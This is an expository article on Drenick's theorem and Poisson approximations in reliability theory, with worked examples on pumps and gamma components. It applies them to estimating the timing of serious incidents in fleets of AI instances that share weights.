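# Drenick's theorem and the timing of failures in fleets of AI systems that share weights

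## Failure rates, series systems and fleets

Drenick's theorem, which R. F. Drenick published in 1960, is a result in reliability theory, the part of probability theory that deals with how long equipment works before it fails. It applies to equipment with many parts, in which the failure of any part stops the whole and each failed part is replaced immediately. If the parts fail independently and each fails only rarely, the times between stoppages very nearly follow an exponential distribution, which describes the gaps between events that occur at random with a constant average rate. This is true almost regardless of how long the individual parts last, even if some wear out with age and others tend to break when new.

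The theorem might also help predict when failures occur in fleets of AI systems. AI developers now run many copies of one model at the same time. The copies have the same weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine how a model responds) and usually the same prompts, or standing instructions, and the same software tools. Developers and regulators both have reason to ask how serious failures will be spread over time, because the developer has to answer for a bad enough failure in even one copy. Drenick's theorem assumes that components fail independently, and the copies have nearly everything in common, though they do suit the theorem in that there are many of them and each seldom fails badly.

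An *instance* is one running copy of an AI system. A *fleet* is all the instances that share the same weights. An *incident* is a failure of an instance that meets a severity threshold chosen in advance.

### Lifetimes and hazards

The *lifetime* T of a component is the time from its start to its failure. Nobody knows it beforehand, so reliability theory treats it as random and describes it by the *survival function*, S(t) = P(T > t), the chance that the component is still working at age t. If a pump is equally likely to last any length of time between zero and ten years, its survival function at four years is 0.6, meaning that six in ten such pumps are still running at that age.

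The *hazard* is the chance of failure per unit of time, given survival so far. It is h(t) = f(t)/S(t), where f is the probability density of the lifetime. For the pump, the hazard is 1/(10 − t) per year. It rises as the pump wears out, from 0.1 per year when new to 0.5 per year at eight years old.

Engineers also speak of a "failure rate", but the term is ambiguous. Collins and Huzurbazar (2014), in *Revisiting Drenick's failure law of complex equipment*, reserve it for the long-run number of failures per unit of time in a system with repairs. If someone replaces each failed pump with a new one, the position needs a new pump every five years on average, so the failure rate is 0.2 per year, although the hazard of the pump in place can be anything from 0.1 per year upwards. The failure rate and the hazard are equal at every age only if pump lifetimes follow an exponential distribution.

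The *coefficient of variation* measures how irregular the lifetimes are. It is the standard deviation divided by the mean, c = σ/μ. The pump has a mean life of 5 years and a standard deviation of about 2.9 years, so its coefficient is about 0.58. Components that all lasted exactly five years would have a coefficient of 0.

### Why engineers want an exponential law

Suppose the hazard is λ at every age. Then S(t) = exp(−λt), which is the exponential law. Its mean and standard deviation are both 1/λ, so its coefficient of variation is 1.

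A component with a constant hazard does not age. If it has lasted for a time s, its chance of lasting t longer is the same as if it were new, so P(T > s + t | T > s) = P(T > t). This is the *memoryless* property, and *Teletraffic engineering and network planning* (Iversen, 2015) states that the exponential is the only continuous distribution that has it. An eight-year-old pump of the kind described above has an expected remaining life of one year, whereas a pump with an exponential lifetime and a mean of five years has an expected remaining life of five years at any age.

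The exponential law describes most single components, such as pumps, poorly, but it is useful because it can be fitted with little data. The mean determines the whole distribution. If the gaps between a system's failures follow an exponential law with a mean of 100 days, the chance of getting through the next 30 days without a failure is exp(−0.3), or 74 per cent. Half of all gaps are shorter than 69 days, and about one in twenty is longer than 300. A more flexible law such as the Weibull, which can represent wear, has a second parameter, and to estimate it an engineer needs enough failures to measure the spread of the gaps as well as their average.

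Rare failures seldom supply enough data to estimate more than an average rate. Collins and Huzurbazar describe the piping in commercial nuclear power plants. A plant may have more than 40 miles of it, in thousands of elements, each with a very low failure rate, and the operating records were only good enough to estimate average rates. Anyone who wants to make a prediction for the whole plant from such data has a strong motive to assume an exponential distribution. This choice also has a principled justification, because the exponential has the largest entropy of all distributions for a positive quantity with a given mean, and so assumes the least beyond that mean. That makes it a reasonable guess, but it isn't evidence that pipe failures follow an exponential distribution.

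*Renewal Model of Reliability for Series Systems* sets out two physical reasons that engineers commonly give for assuming that failures follow the exponential law. The first is that electronic parts do not wear out but fail only when a random shock hits them. The second, which is the idea behind Drenick's theorem, is that sufficiently complex equipment will follow the exponential law if it runs for long enough and its failed parts are replaced. The paper also warns that in many cases equipment does not last long enough to reach that steady state. An AI model that its developer retires after a few months might not reach it either.

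### From one component to many

A *series system* counts as failed as soon as any one component fails. Its *first-failure time*, counted from a stated start, is therefore the smallest of the component lifetimes, min(T₁, …, Tₙ). If the components fail independently, their survival functions multiply:

S_system(t) = S₁(t) × S₂(t) × … × Sₙ(t).

The product of the survival probabilities falls quickly as components are added. If each component has a 99.9 per cent chance of surviving the month, a series system of 1,000 of them has a chance of 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. Multiplying survival functions is equivalent to adding hazards, so the system's hazard is h₁(t) + … + hₙ(t).

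Most equipment goes back into service after a failure. Wu (2022), in *Lower and upper bounds of the superposition of renewal processes and extensions*, models a system as a set of sockets, each holding a component that is replaced as soon as it fails. The failures at one socket form a *renewal process*, meaning that the successive lifetimes T₁, T₂, … are independent and have the same distribution, and the k-th failure comes at time T₁ + … + Tₖ. If the first three pumps in a socket last 4, 7 and 2 years, the failures fall at years 4, 11 and 13. Merging the failures from all the sockets into one stream gives the failures of the system. Wu calls the data "masked" when a log records the times of failures but not the sockets. A list of AI incidents that gives dates but doesn't identify which instance failed is masked in the same sense.

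Replacement is a strong assumption. Engineers distinguish a repair that leaves a component as good as new from a minimal repair, which gets it running again but leaves it "as-bad-as-old", with the same age and weaknesses. An AI instance restarted after an incident is an odd case because its weights are unchanged. It is exactly as good as new, but it still has any flaw it had when new.

A *gap* is the time between two successive failures of the system, Gₖ = Xₖ₊₁ − Xₖ, where Xₖ is the time of the k-th failure. If a system starts on 1 January and fails on the 9th, the 12th and the 30th, its first-failure time is 8 days and its gaps are 3 and 18 days. First-failure times and gaps need separate treatment because the components are all new at the start but not later. In a system of 1,000 of the ten-year pumps, the hazards add up to 100 per year when all the pumps are new, and the first failure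 arrives after 3.7 days on average. After many years, the pumps' ages are thoroughly mixed, a condition known as *equilibrium*. The sockets then produce a total of 200 failures a year, and the average gap is 1.8 days. The gap is shorter than the first-failure time only because some of the pumps are now old.

The simplest stream of failures is the *Poisson process*, in which failures occur at a constant rate λ and the counts in separate intervals are independent. The chance of exactly k failures in a time t is exp(−λt)(λt)ᵏ/k!, and the gaps between failures are independent and exponential with mean 1/λ. Even when the rate stays at two failures a month, about 14 per cent of months have no failures and about 5 per cent have five or more.

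Gaps that are more irregular than this have a coefficient of variation above 1. Nine gaps of one day followed by one of 91 days have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 27, so the coefficient is 2.7. The corresponding measure for counts is the *index of dispersion*, Var N(t)/E N(t), the variance of the number of events in a period divided by its mean. It is 1 for a Poisson process. Iversen calculates it for telephone calls that arrive in batches. If the batches arrive as a Poisson process and their sizes are geometrically distributed with a mean of two calls, the index is 3. A value far from 1 is hard to reconcile with a Poisson process, but a value of 1 does not prove that a stream is Poisson, since other streams can have it too.

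### In what sense a fleet is a series system

It may seem strange to call a fleet a series system, because its instances are not wired together. If one instance deletes a customer's files, the others keep working, and most users never hear of it.

Sherwin and Bossche (1993), in *Series systems*, explain that reliability engineers borrowed "series" and "parallel" from electrical engineering and changed their meaning. In reliability, which term applies depends on how success is defined. Their example is a missile with two booster rockets that fire side by side. The rockets operate in parallel, but for reliability they are in series if the launch needs both, and in parallel if one can fail without spoiling the mission.

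A fleet becomes a series system by the same kind of decision, when somebody rules that any one incident counts as a failure of the whole. A developer who has told the public that its model will not do a certain thing is in this position, because the statement is false if even one instance does it. So is a regulator who must open an investigation, or suspend the model, after the first incident of a given severity. A regulator who would withdraw the model after one incident needs only the time to the first failure, while a developer who expects to repair the model and keep running it also needs the times between failures.

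The series-system description is wrong for the user of one instance. If an instance has an incident once in 1,000 years of running, on average, and the fleet has 100,000 instances, the developer faces 100 incidents a year, or one every three or four days, but the user has only about a one in a thousand chance of an incident that year, whatever the size of the fleet. A business that runs 50 instances and cares about incidents in any of them has a small series system of its own, with an incident every 20 years on average. A business that has three instances do the same job, and suffers only if all three go wrong, has a parallel system.

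A series system can also contain parallel arrangements, as Collins and Huzurbazar note of equipment with built-in spares. If a developer pairs every instance with a monitor that can block harmful actions, an incident requires both the instance and its monitor to fail. Each pair is then one component, and the fleet is a series system of pairs.

The definition of an incident has to come before the count and stay the same throughout. If a developer lowers the severity threshold halfway through the year, the recorded incident rate will rise even though no instance behaves differently.

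### From telephone calls to complex equipment

The mathematics grew out of telephone engineering. An exchange serves thousands of subscribers, each of whom calls rarely and at times that follow no simple law, and engineers needed to predict the combined stream of calls. In 1909 the Danish engineer A. K. Erlang derived the Poisson distribution for the number of calls that reach an exchange in a given period. But Guttorp and Thorarinsdottir, in *What happened to discrete chaos, the Quenouille process, and the sharp Markov property?* (2012), credit Filip Lundberg with inventing the Poisson process in his 1903 Swedish dissertation on insurance risks. The earliest use of the name they found in print dates from 1940.

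Telephone engineers long assumed that many small streams of calls add up to something close to a Poisson process. According to Collins and Huzurbazar, Conny Palm, a Swede who studied telephone traffic, published the first proof in 1943, and the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Khintchine later gave a more rigorous one, which *Random Measures, Theory and Applications* dates to 1955. Iversen compares the result to the central limit theorem. Many sparse independent streams, when merged, tend to a Poisson process over short stretches of time, much as the sum of many small independent quantities tends to a normal distribution. Iversen also reports that 5,916 measured intervals between calls at one transit exchange fit the exponential law well, as they should if the calls form a Poisson process.

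The theorem also applies to equipment, with components in place of subscribers and failures in place of calls. Reliability researchers were approaching this result before Drenick. *Failure of Complex Equipment* (1953) analysed equipment that fails when any one part fails, both when all parts are new and after long use with failed parts replaced. Wu credits Drenick with extending the Poisson limit to components with different lifetime distributions, but Khintchine's conditions, as Collins and Huzurbazar list them, did not require identical streams either. Drenick's result was therefore less new than its name suggests, though engineers still use the name. In *Failure time distributions for complex equipment* (2019), Collins and Warr conclude from the theorem that a system's behaviour may become simpler as it gains components.

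The exponential law assumes that components fail independently, just as telephone subscribers place calls independently of one another. But an input that causes one AI instance to fail is likely to cause others with the same weights to fail, though it may reach them on different days. This can change the timing of incidents without changing their average number, because averages add up whether or not the instances are independent. The fleet of 100,000 could average its 100 incidents a year by having one every few days, or by having none for a thousand years and then 100,000 in an afternoon. The exponential law may therefore not hold when the components are copies of one another.

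## What Drenick's theorem says and why it holds

Drenick published his theorem in a paper titled *The Failure Law of Complex Equipment*. As Collins and Huzurbazar point out, "law" here means a probability distribution, not a universal truth. The result depends on six premises:

1. The components are in series.
2. The components fail independently of one another.
3. Replacement is immediate, and each replacement is as good as new. The failures in socket i then form a renewal process with rate λᵢ, which is one divided by the mean lifetime of the component there.
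4. No component has more than a vanishing share of the total rate. If Λ = λ₁ + … + λₙ, the largest of the ratios λᵢ/Λ must tend to zero as n grows.
5. Few components fail almost immediately after replacement. For small t, the chance Fᵢ(t) = 1 − Sᵢ(t) that component i fails by age t must be at most A·tᵝ, where A and β are positive constants that are the same for every component.
6. The system is in equilibrium.

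As n grows under these premises, the gap G between successive system failures satisfies

P(ΛG > x) → exp(−x).

The gap is multiplied by Λ because the total rate grows without limit as components are added. The gaps themselves shrink towards zero, so only their length relative to the average has a useful limit. For a large but finite system, P(G > t) is therefore approximately exp(−Λt), the exponential law with mean 1/Λ, which depends on the components' lifetime laws only through their means.

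Drenick assumed that components fail independently. Mathematicians later showed that the exponential limit can still hold when components are weakly dependent, and they used Stein's method to bound the error.

The assumption of immediate replacement is less restrictive than it looks. Barlow and Proschan, in *Availability Theory for Multicomponent Systems*, analyse a series system in which repairs take a random time and no component operates while the system is down. If time is measured only while such a system is working, every repair is instantaneous. In an AI fleet, the other instances keep running while somebody restarts the one that failed, so the downtime can instead be counted as part of the time until that instance's next failure.

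The fourth premise can fail even when all the components are identical, because the sockets may differ. *Superimposed Renewal Processes in Reliability* (Wu, 2019) describes a statistical test by Krivtsov and Frankstein for whether one socket is causing most of a system's failures. They illustrate it with a four-cylinder engine, whose four identical spark plugs may not all be under the same stress. AI instances with the same weights could also be under different amounts of stress if one customer gave its instances much harder tasks than other customers did.

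Common lifetime distributions, such as the gamma, lognormal and Weibull, all satisfy the fifth premise. It rules out replacements that fail as soon as they are switched on. If one replacement in five did so, a fifth of all gaps between failures would be about zero, however many components the system had. An AI instance might behave like this if its operator restarted it on the task that had just made it fail.

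### Why the gaps become exponential

Long after the system started, socket i has λᵢ failures per unit of time on average, so the chance that it has one in a short interval dt after a randomly chosen moment is λᵢdt. This chance depends on the lifetime distribution only through its mean. A pump that wears out and a part that tends to break early are equally likely to fail in the next minute if their mean lives are equal and nobody knows how old they are.

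Failures further ahead need one more step. Let Rᵢ be the remaining life of the component now in socket i. For Rᵢ to end between t and t + dt from now, the socket must have a failure in that interval, which has a chance of λᵢdt. The component that fails must also be the one in place now, so it must have had a lifetime longer than t, which has a chance of Sᵢ(t). The density of the remaining life is therefore λᵢSᵢ(t), which equals λᵢ at t = 0 whatever the lifetime law, and

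P(Rᵢ > t) = 1 − λᵢ ∫₀ᵗ Sᵢ(u) du.

The system gets through the next t units of time if every component does. Independence allows these chances to be multiplied:

P(no failure before t) = P(R₁ > t) × P(R₂ > t) × … × P(Rₙ > t).

In a system with thousands of components, the next failure comes so soon that Sᵢ(u) is still close to 1 when it happens. Each factor is then close to 1 − λᵢt, which is close to exp(−λᵢt) because λᵢt is small, so the product is close to exp(−Λt).

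This is the waiting time from a random moment, whereas a gap starts at a failure, when one component, the replacement, is new. If the failure was in socket j, Sⱼ(t) replaces the factor P(Rⱼ > t) in the product. Over a typical gap, the fifth premise keeps Sⱼ(t) close to 1 and the fourth keeps P(Rⱼ > t) close to 1, so the gap has the same exponential limit.

For 1,000 of the ten-year pumps in equilibrium, the formula gives an exact probability of (1 − t/10)²⁰⁰⁰ that none fails in the next t years. Over 0.005 years, the average gap between failures, that probability is 36.78 per cent, compared with 36.79 per cent under the exponential law.

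The lifetimes don't have to be random. Suppose that each of 1,000 components lasts exactly five years, and that their replacement dates are scattered at random over the five-year cycle. The chance that a gap between failures is longer than average is 0.999⁹⁹⁹, or 36.81 per cent, again almost the exponential value. The exponential law comes from the mixture of ages. It describes single gaps and short runs of gaps, but not the whole sequence of failures, which repeats exactly every five years.

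Over periods much longer than a component's life, the failure counts again depend on the distribution of lifetimes. For identical components, the index of dispersion of the counts tends to c², the square of the components' coefficient of variation, however large n is. This limit is one third for the pumps and zero for the components with fixed lives. Wu notes a related limitation, that the merged stream is generally not a renewal process unless the component streams are Poisson. None of this would be noticeable in an AI fleet whose instances each have an incident once in 1,000 years, because nobody will run the fleet for that long.

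The theorem also has a version for counts, in which the number of failures over a period t is nearly Poisson with mean Λt, provided t is not too long. One proof, which Collins and Huzurbazar trace to Koopman in 1950, starts from the binomial distribution. It divides the period into many short slots, each with a small chance of a failure, and lets the number of slots grow. The total tends to a Poisson distribution even if the chances differ from slot to slot, as long as the slots are independent.

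Some formulas in Collins and Huzurbazar's paper contain misprints. The exponential distribution function is printed as 1 − exp(Λt), which is negative for every positive t, instead of 1 − exp(−Λt). The Poisson formula has Λᵏ, and in one place Λᵏt, instead of (Λt)ᵏ, and the binomial version has exp(Λ) instead of exp(−Λ). The paper also misstates one of Khintchine's conditions. As printed, it requires that after a failure in one stream, the chance of another in the same stream within a short time Δt be negligible compared with Δt. Even exponential components don't meet this condition, since for them the chance is about λΔt. The condition should limit the chance of two or more failures within the same short interval.

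### The first failure of a new system

The derivation depends on the components' ages being unknown, but they are known when a system starts with all its components new. Gordon Shellard had already treated this case separately in *Failure of Complex Equipment*.

Suppose that n identical, independent components start together, and that F(t) is about c·tᵝ when t is small. The chance that all of them survive to t is

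(1 − F(t))ⁿ ≈ exp(−nc·tᵝ).

This is a Weibull law with shape β. It is exponential only if β = 1, which requires a new component's hazard to be positive and finite. The ten-year pumps have such a hazard, so the time to their first failure is close to exponential, though its mean is twice the mean gap between failures in equilibrium. Components whose hazard starts at zero have a β above 1, and those that are most fragile when new often have a β below 1.

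A gamma lifetime with shape 2 and scale θ, for example, has β = 2. It is the sum of two independent exponential stages, each with mean θ, like a part that first cracks and then breaks. The part is unlikely to get through both stages quickly, and F(t) is about t²/(2θ²) for small t. In a new system of 1,000 such parts, the first failure comes after 0.040θ on average. The coefficient of variation of the time to first failure is 0.53, close to the Weibull limit of 0.52 and far from the exponential value of 1.

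In equilibrium, the same system has a mean gap of 0.002θ and a coefficient of variation of 0.999. If θ is one year, the first failure comes after about 15 days on average, but failures in equilibrium come about every 18 hours. The ratio between these two times increases as the system grows, because the average wait for the first failure falls roughly in proportion to 1/√n and the average gap falls in proportion to 1/n.

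| Number of gamma components (shape 2) | Mean time to first failure, all new | Mean gap in equilibrium | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.132θ | 0.02θ | 7 |
| 1,000 | 0.040θ | 0.002θ | 20 |
| 10,000 | 0.0126θ | 0.0002θ | 63 |

A β below 1 has the opposite effect. With β = 0.5, having ten times as many components makes the average time to the first failure a hundred times shorter, and the coefficient of variation is 2.2. Many such systems fail very early, while a few run for a long time before their first failure. Chiang and Niu proved that the first period of operation tends to be longer than any later one for a class of systems in which the repairable components have constant hazards and the others do not improve with age. This need not be true of systems whose components are most likely to fail when new.

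The premises of Drenick's theorem about the gaps between failures do not guarantee an exponential time to first failure. For identical components, the gamma law of shape 2 satisfies all those premises, but any conditions that guarantee an exponential first failure must exclude it. Wu credits Drenick with a proof that the time to first failure of a very large series system is approximately exponential. Collins and Huzurbazar add that this requires "somewhat different conditions", and elsewhere in their paper they expect a Weibull law for the first failure of a system that is not in equilibrium. The exponential and Weibull results are compatible, because the exponential is the Weibull law with shape 1.

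### Systems that have not reached equilibrium

In *Series Systems and Reliability Demonstration Tests*, Blumenthal, Greenwood and Herbach (1984) found that during the long period between the first failure and equilibrium, the times between failures are also exponential, but with a mean that changes as the system ages. Failures in a large system behave like a Poisson process whose rate drifts, so a gap between failures is nearly exponential if the rate changes little during it. In a new system of gamma components, the rate starts at zero and climbs steeply before the first failure, so the time to that failure follows a Weibull distribution instead.

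The drift can mislead anyone who tests a young system. In a reliability demonstration test, a buyer runs equipment for a fixed time and accepts it if it fails rarely enough. The consumer's risk is the chance of accepting equipment worse than the buyer's standard. Blumenthal and his co-authors showed that this risk can be unacceptably high if the buyer tests a partly aged system and treats the result as the mean life of a fully aged one.

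The system of 1,000 gamma parts shows how large the error can be. With θ equal to one year, its failure rate at age t is 500(1 − exp(−2t)) per year. A buyer who watched the new system for a tenth of a year, about five weeks, would see 4.7 failures on average. A rule that accepted the system if it had ten or fewer failures in that time would pass it about 99 times in 100. In equilibrium, the system has 50 failures on average in the same length of time.

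Adding components does not bring equilibrium sooner, because how fast the ages mix depends on the components' lifetimes. Components with very regular lifetimes take longest relative to their mean life, and they fail in waves if they start together. If lifetimes follow a gamma distribution with shape 12, which has a coefficient of variation of 0.29, the system's failure rate still swings by about 40 per cent around its long-run value after one mean life, about 8 per cent after two and under 2 per cent after three.

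An AI fleet whose instances each have an incident once in 1,000 years will never reach equilibrium through failures and replacements, but that may not matter much. An instance with fixed weights has no obvious way to wear out. If each instance's hazard is constant and the instances fail independently, the time to the fleet's first incident and all later gaps between incidents are exponentially distributed. An agent that accumulates files and notes as it works might have a hazard that changes with age. Even then, the gaps would be nearly exponential over any period in which the sum of the instances' hazards stayed about the same, and starting the instances on different dates would help keep that sum steady. Equilibrium is therefore the easiest premise for a fleet to do without. Independence is much harder to do without, because the derivation multiplies the instances' survival probabilities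 together.

The kind of repair also affects the long run. Blumenthal, Greenwood and Herbach (1976), in *A Comparison of the Bad as Old and Superimposed Renewal Models*, compared replacement with repairs that leave a component at its old age. The time to first failure is the same in both cases, since nobody has repaired anything yet. In a new, large system the two cases stay close for a while, because few components have failed, but later they diverge. If mechanics patch the gamma parts instead of replacing them, the system's failure rate climbs towards 1,000/θ, twice the rate it would reach with new parts. An agent that resumes after an incident with all its accumulated files is closer to a patched part than to a new one.

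### How many components are enough

A limit as n goes to infinity does not by itself show how closely a system with 50 components follows the exponential law. Collins and Huzurbazar simulated series systems in equilibrium to see how quickly the gaps between failures approach that law. In their first simulation, all the components had gamma lifetimes, with parameters that varied randomly between components. They found the convergence "evident" with as few as ten components. When they mixed Weibull, gamma and lognormal components, the gaps also approached the exponential law, but this took more components.

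Their third simulation concerned the pipes of a nuclear power plant. Fleming had earlier modeled a pipe element as moving through successive stages of damage, with exponential times between stages. Exponential times conflict with research on mechanisms such as stress corrosion cracking. Collins and Huzurbazar kept Fleming's average rates but replaced the exponential times with lognormal, Weibull and inverse Gaussian ones. The lifetime of a single element was then far from exponential. They combined 1,000 elements in series and judged that convergence to an exponential law "appears plausible".

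These comparisons use plotted curves, which show the middle of the distribution better than its tail. A calculation for components with fixed lives suggests what they might miss. With ten such components, 38.7 per cent of gaps are longer than average, against 36.8 per cent under the exponential law, a difference that is hard to see on a graph. But only 0.2 per cent are more than five times the average, against 0.7 per cent under the exponential law. Ten components may therefore be enough to estimate how often the system will get through a typical interval without failure, but too few to estimate how often it will have an exceptionally long run.

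In finite systems, age matters as well as size. In *Renewal Model of Reliability for Series Systems*, Herbach, Greenwood and Blumenthal recalculated the time to the next failure for systems of 64, 256 and infinitely many gamma components, with shapes from 2 to 12. They tabulated it over a range in which it "differs markedly from exponential". This range exists even for infinitely many components, which confirms that having many components does not make the time to the next failure exponential before the system reaches equilibrium.

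Wu simulated larger systems, with 250, 2,000 and 20,000 sockets, all starting new. In one set, every component had a Weibull lifetime with shape 1.5 and scale 20. In the other, the shapes varied between 0.5 and 4 and the scales between 12 and 60. In both sets, the failure rate rose at first and then settled, as it should if the merged stream is a Poisson process with a changing rate. The smallest system gives a noisy estimate of the rate because it has few failures. With identical components, it has about 14 per unit of time in the long run, compared with about 1,100 for the largest. Wu could not check the claim about first failures, because each simulated system has only one first failure.

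Researchers have also derived corrections for systems too small or too young for the limit to apply. According to Wu, Drenick and D. R. Cox each supplied one for a finite number of components, and Blumenthal and colleagues added one for finite age in 1973. Blumenthal's later paper, *New Approximations for the Event Count Distribution for Superimposed Renewal Processes*, covers failure counts in new systems, where the Poisson distribution is inaccurate if the number of components, n, is small or moderate. If a test is so short that no component fails twice, the number of failures follows a formula like the binomial, built from each component's chance of failing once and its chance of not failing at all. One of the approximations he derived from this formula gave excellent results for small n and is easier to use than the exact calculation.

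### What the theorem lends to MIL-HDBK-217F

This mattered to engineers because many of them predicted the reliability of electronic equipment with MIL-HDBK-217F, a US military handbook from 1991. Its method is essentially to assume that every part has an exponential lifetime, look up each part's failure rate, and add the rates to get a constant hazard for the whole system. The handbook has also been widely criticised, and modern textbooks instead recommend lifetime laws such as the Weibull, which can reflect the physical process that makes a part fail.

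People have long argued over the exponential law. In *Probabilistic Reliability Engineering*, Gnedenko and Ushakov (1995) describe two lobbies, the "exponentialists" and the "antiexponentialists". Gnedenko and Ushakov think the useful question is when the law applies, and they list large series systems with replacement among the cases in which failures form a Poisson process.

Collins and Huzurbazar observe that many of the handbook's defenders rely on Drenick's result without naming it. The result partly supports them, because a system of independent parts can have exponentially distributed gaps between failures in equilibrium even if no part has an exponential lifetime. The handbook's false assumption about parts can therefore still lead to a sound prediction about the system. Drenick's contribution was the shape of the distribution around the long-run average. Adding the parts' failure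 rates doesn't require his theorem, because long-run averages add up in any case.

The theorem does not make the handbook's rates accurate, and it does not justify applying the system's long-run rate to new equipment. For the 1,000 gamma parts, the handbook's method predicts an average wait of 0.002θ for the first failure, but the true average is 20 times as long. If the parts are weakest when new, the equipment can instead fail sooner than predicted.

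The theorem also cannot show that the parts are independent. Collins and Huzurbazar argue that good engineering tends to produce systems that fit the premises anyway. Designers look for and remove causes that could make several parts fail together. They also improve the least reliable part first, which evens out the failure rates until no part dominates. In an AI fleet, instances that do similar work already have fairly even failure rates, but the developer cannot remove the shared weights without turning the fleet into a collection of different models.

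## How much local dependence the exponential limit tolerates

Drenick's theorem assumes that components fail independently, which is true of few large systems. Two pumps on one power supply may fail together, and so may five AI instances that work on the same customer's files. The exponential law can still hold if each component depends on only a few others and one failure is seldom accompanied by another.

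Mathematicians call this *local dependence*. Each component i has a *neighbourhood* Aᵢ, a set of components that includes i, and the failures of i are independent of everything that happens outside Aᵢ. If five instances share a customer and nothing else, the neighbourhood of each one is those five. Neighbourhoods can overlap. In a long chain of instances where a bad input can cause failures only in the instance that receives it and the next one, instance 7 has the neighbourhood {6, 7, 8} and instance 8 has {7, 8, 9}.

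### From limit theorems to error bounds

Grigelionis (1963), in *On Convergence of Sums of Step Stochastic Processes to a Poisson Process*, gives necessary and sufficient conditions for the sum of many independent streams of events, each contributing a negligible share, to approach a given Poisson process. In the limit, for any stretch of time, the streams' probabilities of having at least one event must add up to the Poisson mean, and their probabilities of having two or more must add up to zero. This theorem covers the whole stream of events, whereas Drenick's is about the gap between failures. Grigelionis later found simpler conditions and applied them to renewal processes in *To the question on convergence of the sums*.

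Between 1975 and 1985, Banys, Kallenberg and Brown extended the theorem to dependent streams. Their results were limits and did not show how far a finite system might be from a Poisson process. According to Chen and Xia (2011), in *Poisson process approximation for dependent superposition of point processes*, nobody bounded this error until Schuhmacher did in 2005. Schuhmacher's method counts at most one event from each stream, so its Poisson process has a slightly lower mean than the combined stream. Chen and Xia avoid this, and their bounds apply to locally dependent streams.

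They also give a bound for independent renewal processes, which is the setting of Drenick's theorem. For a large number of identical components in equilibrium, the error over a period T is at most about

6 × [2F(T) + G(T)] / (1 − F(T))²,

where F(T) is the chance that a new component fails within T and G(T) is the chance that the component now in place does. For 1,000 of the ten-year pumps over 0.005 years, the average gap between failures, this comes to 0.012. The true error in the chance of no failure is about 0.0001, so the bound is correct but very cautious. Over a whole year it comes to 2.9, which is no use at all, because the distance it limits can never be more than 1.

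### A bound for the number of failures

The result that matters most for a fleet concerns the number of instances that fail in a fixed period. Let Iᵢ be 1 if instance i fails in the period and 0 if it doesn't, let pᵢ be the chance that it fails, and let λ be the sum of all the pᵢ. Chen and Xia show that the distance between the distribution of the number of failures and a Poisson distribution with mean λ is at most

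((1 − exp(−λ))/λ) × Σᵢ [ Σⱼ E(IᵢIⱼ) + Σⱼ pᵢpⱼ ].

The first inner sum runs over the other members of the neighbourhood Aᵢ, and the second runs over all its members, including i.

The term E(IᵢIⱼ) is the chance that i and j both fail in the period. It is large if the failure of one makes the failure of the other likely. The term pᵢpⱼ is what that chance would be if the two were independent. The sum of these pᵢpⱼ terms grows with the size of the neighbourhood, so a large neighbourhood makes the bound worse even if its members hardly affect each other.

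Both terms come from Stein's method, which Chen and Xia (2006) explain in *Poisson process approximation*. The method starts from the fact that a count W has a Poisson distribution with mean λ exactly when E[λf(W + 1)] = E[Wf(W)] for every bounded function f. Each instance i contributes pᵢE[f(W + 1)] to the left side and E[Iᵢf(W)] to the right. Let Wᵢ be the number of failures outside i's neighbourhood. If we replace W with Wᵢ on the left and with Wᵢ + 1 on the right, both contributions equal pᵢE[f(Wᵢ + 1)], because Iᵢ is independent of Wᵢ. The first replacement ignores every failure in the neighbourhood, including i's own, which produces the terms pᵢpⱼ. The second ignores only the failures of the other members, which produces the terms E(IᵢIⱼ). The factor (1 − exp(−λ))/λ is the most that the relevant functions f can change when the count rises by one. It is about 1/λ when λ is large, so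 the bound does not grow merely because there are more failures to count.

The distance in the bound is the *total variation distance*. For every set of possible counts, one can compare the chance that the number of failures falls in the set with the chance that the Poisson distribution gives it. The total variation distance is the largest of these differences. One possible set contains only the number zero, so the bound also limits the error in the chance of no failure:

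|P(no failure) − exp(−λ)| ≤ the bound.

Applied to the period from 0 to t, the bound therefore limits the difference between the probability that the first failure comes after t and the exponential value.

### A fleet of 10,000 instances

Suppose a fleet has 10,000 instances, each with a 10⁻⁴ chance of failing in a given week, so λ = 1. If the instances are independent, each neighbourhood contains one instance and the bound is 0.00006.

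Now suppose the instances work in groups of five. If one member fails, each of the others has a 1 per cent chance of failing in the same week, a hundred times its usual chance. Each pair in a group then has a 10⁻⁴ × 0.01 = 10⁻⁶ chance of failing together. An instance has four companions, so the first term is 10,000 × 4 × 10⁻⁶ = 0.04. The second term is 10,000 × 5 × 10⁻⁸ = 0.0005. Multiplying the sum of the two terms by the factor in front, 1 − exp(−1), or 0.632, gives a bound of about 0.026.

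For identical instances, the bound reduces to (1 − exp(−λ)) × (a + b), where a is the average number of companions that fail in the same week as a given failed instance, and b is the average number of failures in a neighbourhood in any week. In the groups of five, a is 0.04 and b is 0.0005, so a accounts for nearly all of the bound. If a failure gave each companion a 10 per cent chance of failing instead of 1 per cent, the bound would be 0.25, and at 50 per cent it would be more than 1.

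With the 1 per cent chance, the actual error is smaller than 0.026. If three or more failures in one group are rare enough to ignore, the chance that a group has at least one failure is 0.00049, slightly less than the sum of the five chances, 0.0005. The chance that none of the 2,000 groups has a failure during the week is 37.5 per cent, compared with 36.8 per cent under the Poisson law. Dependence makes a week without failures slightly more likely here because some failures fall in weeks that already have one.

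Chen and Xia can bound the error for the whole pattern of failures, including the gaps between them, if they further assume that the times of the failures within the week are independent of one another and of which instances fail. This assumption rules out one failure setting off another a few minutes later. The bound lacks the factor in front, so it is 0.0405 for the groups of five.

In a large fleet, the bound depends heavily on how close together in time companions fail. A fleet 168 times as big, with 1.68 million instances, would average one failure an hour instead of one a week. If the failures in a group share a cause but are spread independently over the week, a companion of a failed instance has only about a 0.006 per cent chance of failing in the same hour, and the bound for one hour is 0.00015. If the shared cause instead makes companions fail within seconds of each other, the bound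 stays at about 0.025 however large the fleet is.

The bound is uninformative if the neighbourhood is the whole fleet, and with shared weights it may well be. A failure in one instance is some evidence of a weakness that every instance has, so no instance is strictly independent of any other. The second term then adds up to 10,000 × 10,000 × 10⁻⁸ = 1, which contributes 0.63 to the bound. Even if pairs of instances failed together no more often than independent ones would, the first term would contribute about as much again. The total would be 1.26, which is too large to rule anything out.

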